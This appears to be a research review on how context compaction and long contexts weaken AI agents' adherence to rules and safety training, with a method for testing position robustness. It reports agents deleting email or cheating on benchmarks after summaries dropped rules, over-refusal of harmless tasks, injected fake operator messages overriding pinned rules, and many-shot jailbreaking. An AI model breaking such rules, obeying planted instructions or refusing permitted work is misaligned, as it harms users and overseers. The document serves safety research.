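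GLM-5.1's good record came largely from its summaries. Three agents broke 7–13% of the company rules when they worked from GLM-5.1's summaries and 33–93% when they worked from DeepSeek's. GLM-5.1 itself broke 53% with DeepSeek's summaries. The width of the DeepSeek range shows that the agent matters too, although the paper concludes that only the summarizer determines the outcome. Microsoft recommends using a smaller, cheaper model to write summaries. An operator who does this should test what that model leaves out, even if the main agent is reliable.

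The 30% violation rate also depends on very short summaries. When the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Longer summaries would probably lead to fewer violations than the main experiment suggests.

### How often summaries keep instructions

Wang and colleagues put 15 constraints into the first user message of long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, only 17% survived compaction. That average includes two simple methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Results for the other methods ranged from 0% to 98%. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions and 7% in chats. The researchers had assembled each chat from many separate conversations, so an instruction from the first conversation may have looked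 out of date.

Summaries kept a much larger share of users' constraints in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 sessions with coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of the statements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. A second judge model found a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, but the same pattern across the three types.

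More than a third of the constraints in Salle and colleagues' study described the product itself, whereas Wang and colleagues studied only constraints on how an agent carries out its task. For an instruction such as "don't send anything," Wang and colleagues' 36% loss is therefore a better guide to the risk than Salle and colleagues' 19% average.

### Why task benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on three benchmarks of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were similarly stable. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse at reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38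 instead of about 0.60.

The program-rebuilding task began with three rules against cheating: the agent could not copy the original program, it could not use the internet, and its own program had to be original. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the models were prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The models that left out the most rules also tended to summarize their context most often, so part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models had runs long enough to reach a tenth.

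An agent that loses the details of its work can reread the files it has written, but it can't recover the rules this way because they were only in the conversation. The benchmark tests whether the program works, not how the agent made it. Salle and colleagues rescored two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The average score was then 0.03 below the task mean in runs without compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions. But longer runs have more compactions and more chances to break a rule, so this difference doesn't show that compaction caused the violations.

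When the researchers tested that link directly, they found no clear effect. On the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the latest summary had dropped it and in 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it did so before the first compaction.

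These results are compatible with *Governance Decay*, where every session ended with a request to break the rule. In ordinary work, the occasion to break a rule may never arise, and it didn't for half of the dropped constraints in the coding sessions. Breaking a dropped rule about code style may do little harm, but losing a ban on deleting email can cause serious damage the first time the ban would have applied.

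### Carrying rules forward

Asking the model to preserve constraints when it summarizes a chat helps, but not enough. When Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's summary prompt with a request to preserve every lasting constraint, retention in the long chats rose from 1% to 25% for GPT-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for a Qwen3 model.

Storing the constraints separately from the summary worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived, restated any lasting constraint in one sentence, and added it to a list. After compaction, the software appended the list to the summary. The list contained 90–95% of the constraints, depending on the type of session. In a test with two possible actions, the share of compliant choices rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to 93–96%.

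In chats, however, the list missed 17% of the constraints on actions, the kind that would stop an agent from sending or deleting something. It covers only what users write, so it would miss a rule in a file. The method also never removes constraints, so a rule that the user later withdraws could remain in force.

*Governance Decay* proposes constraint pinning, in which the software copies the exact text of a rule back into the context after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in the main tests and took only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted context. But when a message posed as an update from the operator, agents broke pinned rules in 17% of trials. They still did so in 10% of trials when the pinned text warned that messages couldn't override it.

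A simpler method that keeps the oldest turn and the newest ones also resulted in no violations, but it protects only rules stated at the start. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult. This did not improve task scores, and an agent that no longer has a rule in its context may have no reason to look for it.

An agent can still break a rule that has been carried forward into its context, as it did in 13 of the 100 inbox continuations that restated the instruction. For actions that are hard to undo, the software can enforce the limit itself. The delete tool in Wang and colleagues' simulation had no separate approval step. If the software had required the user to approve each deletion, the agent could not have deleted email without permission, no matter what the summary left out.

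## Whether safety training covers long and mixed contexts

Some models refuse less often when a harmful request is far from the reply, and Meta SecAlign resists planted instructions in an abstract but not in a full paper. Both failures may occur because developers teach safety behavior mostly with short examples, while models in use face long contexts that mix instructions, documents and tool results.

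### The argument and its evidence

The argument has three premises:

1. Most of the examples that developers use for safety training are short.
2. In a short example, the harmful request comes right before the reply.
3. A model that has learned to refuse in this layout may not refuse when the request is elsewhere or has a long document next to it.

There is good evidence that public safety datasets consist of short examples. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used ones, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, as relatively short. Hadeliya and colleagues note that earlier safety tests also used short prompts. For commercial models, the claim that safety training uses short examples is mostly an inference, because developers rarely publish the lengths of those examples. The most relevant disclosure, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reports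 that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests a gap in the earlier training, but the finding concerns instructions in general, and OpenAI gives no figures.

In a training example with one message and one reply, the two are almost by definition adjacent, separated only by the few tokens of the assistant header. A longer conversation adds text before the final request, but that request usually still comes right before the reply. The claim that safety data contains few examples in which a long document follows the request is still an inference.

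The main question is whether refusal carries over to layouts missing from the training data, and only experiments can answer it. Training can have a narrow effect, as when it mostly changes the first few words of a reply. But models also apply much of what they learn from short examples to longer inputs, so they may still refuse in layouts they weren't trained on.

### The same instruction with and without a document

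The largest comparison comes from *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from Huang and colleagues' dataset of the same name. Paid workers searched the web for documents on topics such as fraud and hate speech. For each document, they wrote three instructions that could lead to an unsafe reply, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words.

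Each of 16 models received every instruction on its own, before the document, and after the document. Three copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles judged the replies, and their verdicts matched human labels on 92% of 500 replies. The table shows six of the models. The last column is the square of the first score.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe in both orders with the document | Expected from two independent tries |
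|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule. With a document, a case counts as safe only if the replies in both orders are safe, whereas the instruction alone needs only one safe reply. Even a model unaffected by the document would score lower, because it would have two chances to fail. If failures in the two orders were independent, the scoring rule would account for all of Mixtral's drop and three-quarters of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but less than a third of Llama-3.1-8B's.

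Failures probably aren't independent, since an instruction that leads to an unsafe reply in one order is likely to do so in the other, so the arithmetic explains less. Whether or not failures are independent, if 13.4% of cases were safe in both orders, the average safety rate over the two orders can't exceed (100 + 13.4)/2, or 56.7%. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore at least 17.5 points less safe per reply when it had the document. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the minimum drop by the same calculation is only about one point.

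Some instructions also make little sense on their own. One is to rewrite an article to claim that all wars are just. Without the article, a model might ask for it, which would presumably count as safe. But rewriting and summarizing make up less than a quarter of the cases, and safety fell for every type of task, including question answering.

The scores combine the two orders, so they can't show which position was safer. Lu and colleagues describe two cases, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama-3.1-70B, in which the model complied when the instruction came before the document and responded safely when it came after. They suggest that thousands of tokens distracted the model from the instruction's harmfulness. The cases fit Shah and colleagues' finding that models refused less often when a request came at the start of a long prompt, but two selected cases don't show how often this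 happens.

### Related text, length and reminders

To find out what it was about the documents that made models less safe, Lu and colleagues gave four models 400 of the instructions alone or with one of three texts of the same length:

- random words
- a document about a different kind of harm
- the original document

All four models were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents affected safety about equally. For the two Llama models, the differences among the three texts were small, so almost any added text made these models less safe. The scoring rule can't explain differences among the texts, because it treats all three the same way.

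A second test varied the length of the documents. The researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and built shorter documents from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with just 500 words, and more text made little difference. Some of that first drop may come from the scoring rule, because without a document the two orders are the same prompt. But 500 words is only about a page, so a lack of long training examples can't fully explain the GPT models' drop in safety. Their training may have included too few examples that paired a harmful instruction with a related document of any length.

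Lu and colleagues suggest that a related document activates harmful knowledge the model already has. In two of their examples, the reply included harmful details that weren't in the document, and the same model refused when given the instruction without the document. A document may also make a harmful request look like an ordinary reading task, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Safety reminders recovered much of the loss. The researchers tried one that tells the model to respond responsibly and a stronger one that tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

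| Model | With document, no reminder | With document, mild reminder | With document, strong reminder | Instruction alone, strong reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 87.4% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.1% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 60.2% | 84.4% | 96.2% |

With the strong reminder, GPT-4o's score with a document was almost exactly what two independent tries at 97.9% would give. The model could evidently respond safely when given a document, but its training had not made this the default. A real gap remained for the two small models. However, the benchmark contains only instructions meant to produce unsafe replies, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The results don't show how many harmless requests the reminders would cause a model to refuse.

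### Results from newer models

The models Lu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the newer evidence comes from different kinds of tests. GPT-4o mini is a useful point of comparison because Fu and colleagues also tested it. It gave safe replies to 97% of Fu and colleagues' stated harmful requests in contexts of 64,000 tokens, but to 37% of Lu and colleagues' much shorter cases.

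The two studies differed more in their requests and scoring than in context length. Fu and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, an older public collection of openly harmful requests that developers could easily have covered in training, and they did not count partial compliance as a failure. Lu and colleagues chose instructions that were likely to cause trouble, but many of these, such as the one about wars, are less clearly harmful. GPT-4o mini therefore kept refusing obviously harmful requests in long contexts, but not less obvious ones. The same may be true of the newer models that did well on Fu and colleagues' stated requests.

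Two studies of models that read images and text provide more direct evidence about the content of training data. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that models with safety training on single exchanges did well on single-exchange tests, but their safety fell by more than 40% in conversations of several turns. Training on multi-turn conversations improved safety in both settings. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) also reports that four existing training methods raised scores on standard tests but did poorly on a multi-turn test.

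Both papers propose their own multi-turn training methods, and a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn results makes those methods look more useful. Multi-turn tests also let a user approach a harmful goal in small steps, so they change more than where the request appears. The results support the claim that training on single exchanges doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, but they don't show that the position of a request is the reason.

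The strongest agents stay safe much more reliably. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested agents on long tasks that involve tools and found unsafe completion rates of 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% for Llama-3.3-70B, but 58% for Mistral Large 3. Some agents stayed within safe limits at first but crossed them later in the same task, which was rare among the strongest models and much more common among weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6's low rate came with refusals of 17% of harmless tasks, whereas Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% of them.

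Even a strong agent can fail if it gets enough attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 3% in a single run and 8% when a failure in any of five runs counted. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 42%. If failures had been independent across runs, the five-run rates would have been about 14% and 73%, so the failures were concentrated in certain scenarios.

### Safety training with long examples

If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Huang and colleagues built a training set of 17,000 long examples, averaging 40,900 tokens each, with safe replies. The examples cover three situations: a misleading or harmful question about harmless text, a context with some harmful content, and a context that is harmful throughout. The researchers trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

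The benchmark has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long contexts. Typically, one option reflects a misunderstanding of the task, one reflects a failure to find the relevant information, one acknowledges the danger but is still unsafe, and one is safe. Training raised the share of safe choices in all six models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. Most of the improvement came within 400 training steps, or 3,200 examples.

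The researchers also made a version of the training set with the same questions and replies but without the long text. Training on this version is the closest available test of whether safety learned from short examples carries over to long contexts. In the table, each training set is mixed in equal parts with general long-context examples unrelated to safety. Scores are percentages of safe choices.

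| Safety examples used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| New examples without the long text | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| New examples with the long text | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Huang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that combining short safety examples with general long-context training does not produce long-context safety. In both models, the new examples without the long text produced more than 60% of the gain, so much of what the models learned from short examples carried over to long contexts. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are also short but helped far less, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered more than their length. The long text added another 4 to 5 points. With 1,000 questions, a difference that small could be chance in one model, but it occurred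 in both.

Training on the long examples also improved safety on short inputs. On short adversarial requests, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 5.9 to 13.8 after training on the shortened examples and to 33.7 after training on the full ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed nearly the same pattern. If models learned safety separately for each layout, the long examples should not have helped more with short requests than the short examples did.

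The benefits extended beyond the training length, but unevenly between the two models. At 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training input, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49.6 to 64.6, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 49.3 to 50.7. Lu and colleagues also point out that the test asks models to choose a safe answer from a list, which doesn't show that they would write one.

In 2024 Anil and colleagues reported many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long context full of examples of harmful compliance makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues cite this work and Meta's report on Llama 3 as evidence that models are easier to attack in long contexts. Their benchmark groups such runs of examples with other contexts that are harmful throughout, including crime fiction. On that group, training raised the share of safe choices from 30% to 42% for Llama-3.1-8B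 and from 54% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. The other four models also improved.

Adding long examples unrelated to safety may not make a model safer. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B using rewards from a safety classifier, then repeated the training with 1,970 additional questions about Wikipedia passages. With the added questions, the model became more helpful, but its harmfulness fell by less than it did without them. The effect on safety is uncertain because the untrained model's helpfulness score differed between the two comparisons, which suggests that the test prompts also changed. The "long-context" prompts had at most 1,000 words, which suggests that safety training examples are usually short.

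### Training for every position

None of these training sets deliberately varies where the important text appears. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) did vary its position, but to train models to find facts. They suspected that ordinary training teaches models to favor the beginning and end of the context, because the next word in a text depends mostly on nearby words and, in later training, the influential system message usually comes first.

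To counter this, the researchers took passages of about 128 tokens, had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about them, and shuffled each passage into unrelated text. Context lengths were spread evenly from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and a passage could appear anywhere. About 1.1 million examples had questions that depended on one passage, and another 300,000 had questions that depended on two or more. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these and some shorter examples.

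On three retrieval tasks with contexts of about 32,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 85.9%, and the gap between positions shrank from 56.2 to 13.9 points. General knowledge hardly changed, with the MMLU score going from 59.3 to 59.2. As in Wu and colleagues' small networks, the effect of position depended heavily on the training examples.

A developer could use the same method for safety by placing harmful requests, standing rules and planted instructions at random positions in the context and training the model to respond correctly to each. But An and colleagues tested only retrieval, and safety training would also have to teach the model which text to obey.

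### Reward models that misjudge long inputs

Long training examples help little if the training process can't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that evaluates replies in place of a person. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models work when the reply depends on a long context.

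In one experiment, four models were given a question, a context and two replies, and asked which reply was better. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most of the models did well, and the best was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one of the two tasks.

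Scores that far below chance can't come from guessing. The researchers found that the judges often ignored the required format or the context, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Some of the errors are therefore unusable verdicts, which a developer could detect and discard. A plausible but wrong verdict is more dangerous because it would reward the wrong behavior.

The full benchmark also includes safety comparisons. Qwen2.5-72B chose the better reply in 74% of them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 38%. Tang and colleagues trained four smaller judges in two stages. In the first, they had a strong model judge replies using only the relevant parts of the context, then restored the rest of the text and trained the smaller judges on the strong model's verdicts. In the second, they trained the judges to give explanations that matched their verdicts. Accuracy on the safety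 comparisons rose from between 25% and 50% to between 57% and 61%, still only a little better than chance.

Commercial developers may have better reward models. If they don't, adding long examples to reinforcement learning could teach a model little about safety, or even make it less safe. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on prepared safe replies, without a reward model.

### What developers report

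OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The statement includes no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of earlier replies or the user's persistence. It is still important evidence because OpenAI can observe conversations far longer than those in most experiments.

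Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. On requests for self-harm instructions, the updated GPT-5 was safer than before and its safety declined less as the conversation went on, so developers can evidently reduce the decline.

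Long conversations also create the opposite problem, where the latest message looks harmless but the warning signs came much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that the company had trained models to use such signs. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the starting rates. For signs that came up in separate conversations, another model writes short notes that ChatGPT can read later. The notes bring the relevant text into the current context, much as restating a rule does.

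OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists attempts to bypass its safety training significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs. One test used automated attackers that adapted over several turns and were not part of the model's training. The improvement here is evidence that safety training can carry over to unfamiliar conversations. In simulated long conversations about mental health, a grader checked every reply, not only the last. This catches earlier failures, but an average over all replies can hide a decline near the end.

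Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and the two don't always change together. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. In its July system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was about as safe overall as Claude Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to reflect newer threats and found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

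Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists long context among the capabilities the company evaluated, but capability scores can't replace safety tests. Multi-turn safety tests can't replace safety tests in long contexts either, because ten turns of chat can be shorter than one pasted report, and the latest request still comes right before the reply.

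## How to test whether safety behavior is robust to position

To find out whether a model would treat a request differently if it came 50,000 tokens earlier, a tester has to place the same request at different points in the same text and record what the model does each time. The design below needs only access to a model, a few hundred test items and simple software.

### Building the contexts

The part of the context that the tester moves depends on the behavior being tested. To test whether a model follows a standing rule, the tester moves the rule and leaves a request that would violate it at the end of the context. To test refusal, the tester moves the harmful request. To test resistance to injected text, the tester moves the planted line within a document and keeps the user's request in place.

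To put an item of m tokens at relative position p in a text of L tokens, the tester puts p × (L − m) tokens of filler before the item and the rest after it. For example, a 100-token item at 25% of a 16,100-token text has 4,000 tokens before it and 12,000 after it. Chen and colleagues used this method in LongGuard, but counted words instead of tokens.

| What varies | Settings | How to isolate its effect |
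|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Keep the item, filler and length the same |
| Total length | No filler, then 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens | Also fill each length with copies of the item |
| Filler | Unrelated articles, related documents, tool output | Use the same number of tokens and the same position |
| Role | System, user, tool | Keep the item at the same token and move only the role markers |
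| Behavior | Standing rule, harmful request, injected text | Give every item a harmless twin |

The table allows 405 combinations, not counting the no-filler condition. Some make little sense, such as a stranger's text in the system prompt, and few testers could run all the rest. A practical plan is to run all five positions at all three lengths with one kind of filler and the usual role, then vary filler and role at a single length.

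To separate the effect of distance from the end from that of context length, a tester can place the same item 4,000 tokens from the end of a 16,000-token context and a 64,000-token context (75% and about 94% of the way through). To separate the effect of role from that of position, a tester can end the system message just after a rule in one version and just before it in another, which changes the rule's role from system to user while keeping it at nearly the same token position.

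A company or regulator that wants this kind of test would have to specify where in the context the harmful requests appear. A requirement for "long-context safety testing" alone would allow a test in which every harmful request comes last.

### Controls

The no-filler baseline measures how the model behaves without the effects of position or length. If a model complies with 20% of harmful requests on their own and 22% in a 64,000-token context, little of its unsafe behavior is due to the context.

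A tester can separate the effect of dilution from that of length by repeating the item, as Chen and colleagues did for classifiers. Matched padding like Gamage's is better for standing rules, because hundreds of copies of a rule would be so unnatural that a tester would learn little from the result.

Putting a matching harmless request in the same position shows whether the model can still read and act on text there. A manual check in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* showed that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with harmful text in the middle only because they ignored it, not because they refused.

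The twin differs by behavior:

- For a harmful request, it is a harmless request of similar length and difficulty.
- For a rule, it is a request that the rule permits.
- For injected text, it is the same document without the planted line.

A control run without the attack shows how often the attacker's preferred result occurs anyway. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes on LongPIBench whether or not the text contained a plain demand for approval. The attack had no measurable effect, but without the control it would have appeared to work more than a quarter of the time.

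A strict score counts a pair as correct only if the model handles the harmful version safely and completes the harmless one. A model that refuses everything gets 0%.

### Four scores that can disagree

Let y be 1 if the model behaves safely on item i at position p, and 0 otherwise. With n items, the safety rate at a position is

s_p = (sum of y over all items) / n

From the five rates and the individual results, a tester can calculate four scores:

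- average = (s_0 + s_25 + s_50 + s_75 + s_100) / 5
- worst position = the lowest of the five rates
- gap between ends and middle = (s_0 + s_100) / 2 − (s_25 + s_50 + s_75) / 3
- safe everywhere = the share of items for which y = 1 at all five positions

In this invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful requests at every position. The figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

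| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at 0% | 90 | 98 |
| Safe at 25% | 90 | 94 |
| Safe at 50% | 90 | 84 |
| Safe at 75% | 90 | 94 |
| Safe at 100% | 90 | 98 |
| Average | 90 | 93.6 |
| Worst position | 90 | 84 |
| Gap between ends and middle | 0 | 7.3 |
| Safe everywhere | 62 | 82 |

Model A is better on its worst position and on the gap, while Model B is better on the average and on the share of requests it handles safely at every position. Model A's 50 failures involve 38 different requests, because moving a request often changes whether the model fails on it. Model B's 32 failures involve only 18 requests.

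The most relevant score depends on who chooses the position. An operator whose rule is always in the system prompt needs the safety rate for that position at the context lengths the product reaches. If an attacker can try the same request in several positions, the most relevant score is the share of requests that are handled safely in every position, and Model A's consistent 90% is misleading.

The gap between the average safety rate at the two ends and the average in the middle can be zero even when position has a large effect. For example, a model that is safe 100% of the time at the start, 80% at each of the three middle positions and 60% at the end has a gap of zero, because the two ends also average 80%. Testers should therefore always publish the five separate rates.

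The share of items that are safe at every position has the same weakness as LongSafety's both-orders rule. It falls as the number of positions grows, even if position has no effect. As a control, a tester can run each item five times at one position and count the share that is safe all five times. If Model A also scores 62% on this control, its failures are random and don't depend on position.

### How many items

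With 100 items, random variation is large. If a model is safe on 50 of them, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 40.4% to 59.6%, or 9.6 points either side. If it is safe on 90, the interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. Liu and colleagues report the 9.6-point margin for LongPIBench and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences whose intervals overlap substantially.

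Suppose a tester wants to detect a 5-point difference between two positions, with rates near 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With different items at each position, the number needed per position is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Five positions would then take 7,850 items. Testing the same items at every position takes far fewer, because an item that is easy at one position tends to be easy at the others, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two positions. For results that are simply safe or unsafe, with one run per item, it becomes

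n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of items whose outcome differs between the two positions. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 620 items if d is 20% and about 306 if d is 10%. You can estimate d with a small pilot.

Running each item several times also helps, since a model's answer can vary from run to run. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, just to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behavior under test and can make the scores noisier.

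More runs can't fully replace more items, because results for the same item aren't independent. A test of 100 items at five positions and three lengths produces 1,500 results. If any two results for the same item have a correlation of 0.5, those 1,500 give about as much precision as 188 independent results. Treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of 2.5 points, when it is actually about 7.

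The remedy is to treat each item and its variants as one cluster. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that clustering by passage tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library for paired and clustered comparisons. Its reanalysis of one public leaderboard found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant.

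Testers should also choose the main comparison before seeing the results. Five positions make ten pairs, and comparing all ten will often produce a statistically significant difference by chance.

### Why the worst position looks worse than it is

The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. If a model is safe 90% of the time at every position, each estimate from 100 items has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest of five independent estimates is then about 86.5% on average, or 1.16 standard errors below the true value. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates averages about 7 points, although the true gap is zero.

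Testing more items per position reduces the bias. With 1,000 items per position, the expected minimum is 88.9%. Using the same items at every position also reduces the bias, because the estimates tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between estimates is 0.6, the expected minimum with 100 items per position is about 87.8%. Testing more positions increases the bias.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the same problem in comparisons of how well a model works for different groups of people. They show that several common measures of difference, including the variance, come out too high on average when the group estimates are noisy. For the variance there is a simple correction:

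corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average sampling variance within them

For Model B, the observed variance of the five rates is 32.8. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 5.7 leaves 27.1, and the square root of this, 5.2 points, is an estimate of how much safety really varies by position. This calculation assumes that the groups are independent. When the same items appear at every position, some of the noise is common to all five rates and doesn't add to the variance between them, so subtracting the full sampling variance would correct too much.

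Lum and colleagues also warn against using an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating a score on random resamples of the data. Each resample adds noise that further inflates the measured differences, so the resulting interval can miss the true value far more often than it should.

To estimate the rate of safe behavior at the worst position, a tester can split the test items into two halves, find the position with the lowest rate in one half, and report that position's rate in the other. This removes the bias from picking the lowest number, but each half has fewer items, and the chosen position may not be the true worst.

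### Errors by automated judges

A large test produces thousands of replies, so testers usually have another model judge them. If the judge also has to read the long context, its errors can look like position effects in the model under test.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had judges choose the better of two replies to long inputs. Kev-4B, a small judge, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens and fell to 44% at 64,000, though the last figure comes from only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% throughout. Two other judges scored 0% at 64,000 tokens, mostly because the input exceeded their 32,000-token windows and the service rejected it. Testers should count such rejections separately from wrong verdicts.

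A judge that misses more unsafe replies on long inputs can make a model seem to become safer as the context grows, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Suppose that at every length, 80% of the model's replies are safe and the judge correctly labels 97% of those. If the judge also catches 95% of the unsafe replies on short inputs but only 60% on long ones, the measured safety rate is 78.6% on short inputs and 85.6% on long ones.

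Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the measured rate. With U for the judge's unsafe recall and S for its safe recall, the formula is

true rate = (measured rate + U − 1) / (U + S − 1)

For the long inputs, this gives (0.856 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.57 = 80%. The tester needs human labels to estimate U and S, and these estimates add uncertainty. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe human-labeled replies, the corrected figure would have a margin of error of about ±6 points, no matter how many replies the judge scored.

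A single pair of values for U and S isn't enough if the judge's accuracy changes with length or position. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model it evaluates, and the same caution applies to lengths. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that lets the judge's error rates differ between parts of the test set. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that position bias grew with length in some judges of spoken conversations and stayed stable in others.

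It is often simpler to show the judge only the item and the reply, without the filler. The tester can do this because they wrote the item and know where it is, and it makes the judge's task equally long for every position. This doesn't work when the reply depends on the document. Lu and colleagues give the example of a reply that repeats attack methods from a document to explain defenses, which can look unsafe out of context. GPT-4o mini alone was right on 86% of their labeled replies, compared with 92% for their three-part judge, which also summarizes the document.

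Some violations are only visible across several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a customer who mentions a dairy allergy and, in the same message, tells an ordering agent to confirm the order. The cart already contains dairy products, but a judge scoring only the final reply can't see that. Judges also struggle to notice when an agent breaks its guidelines. In *CompliBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best reward model caught only about half of the violations. Where possible, a program should check the outcome directly, for example by searching the reply for the forbidden address or checking whether the agent sent an email.

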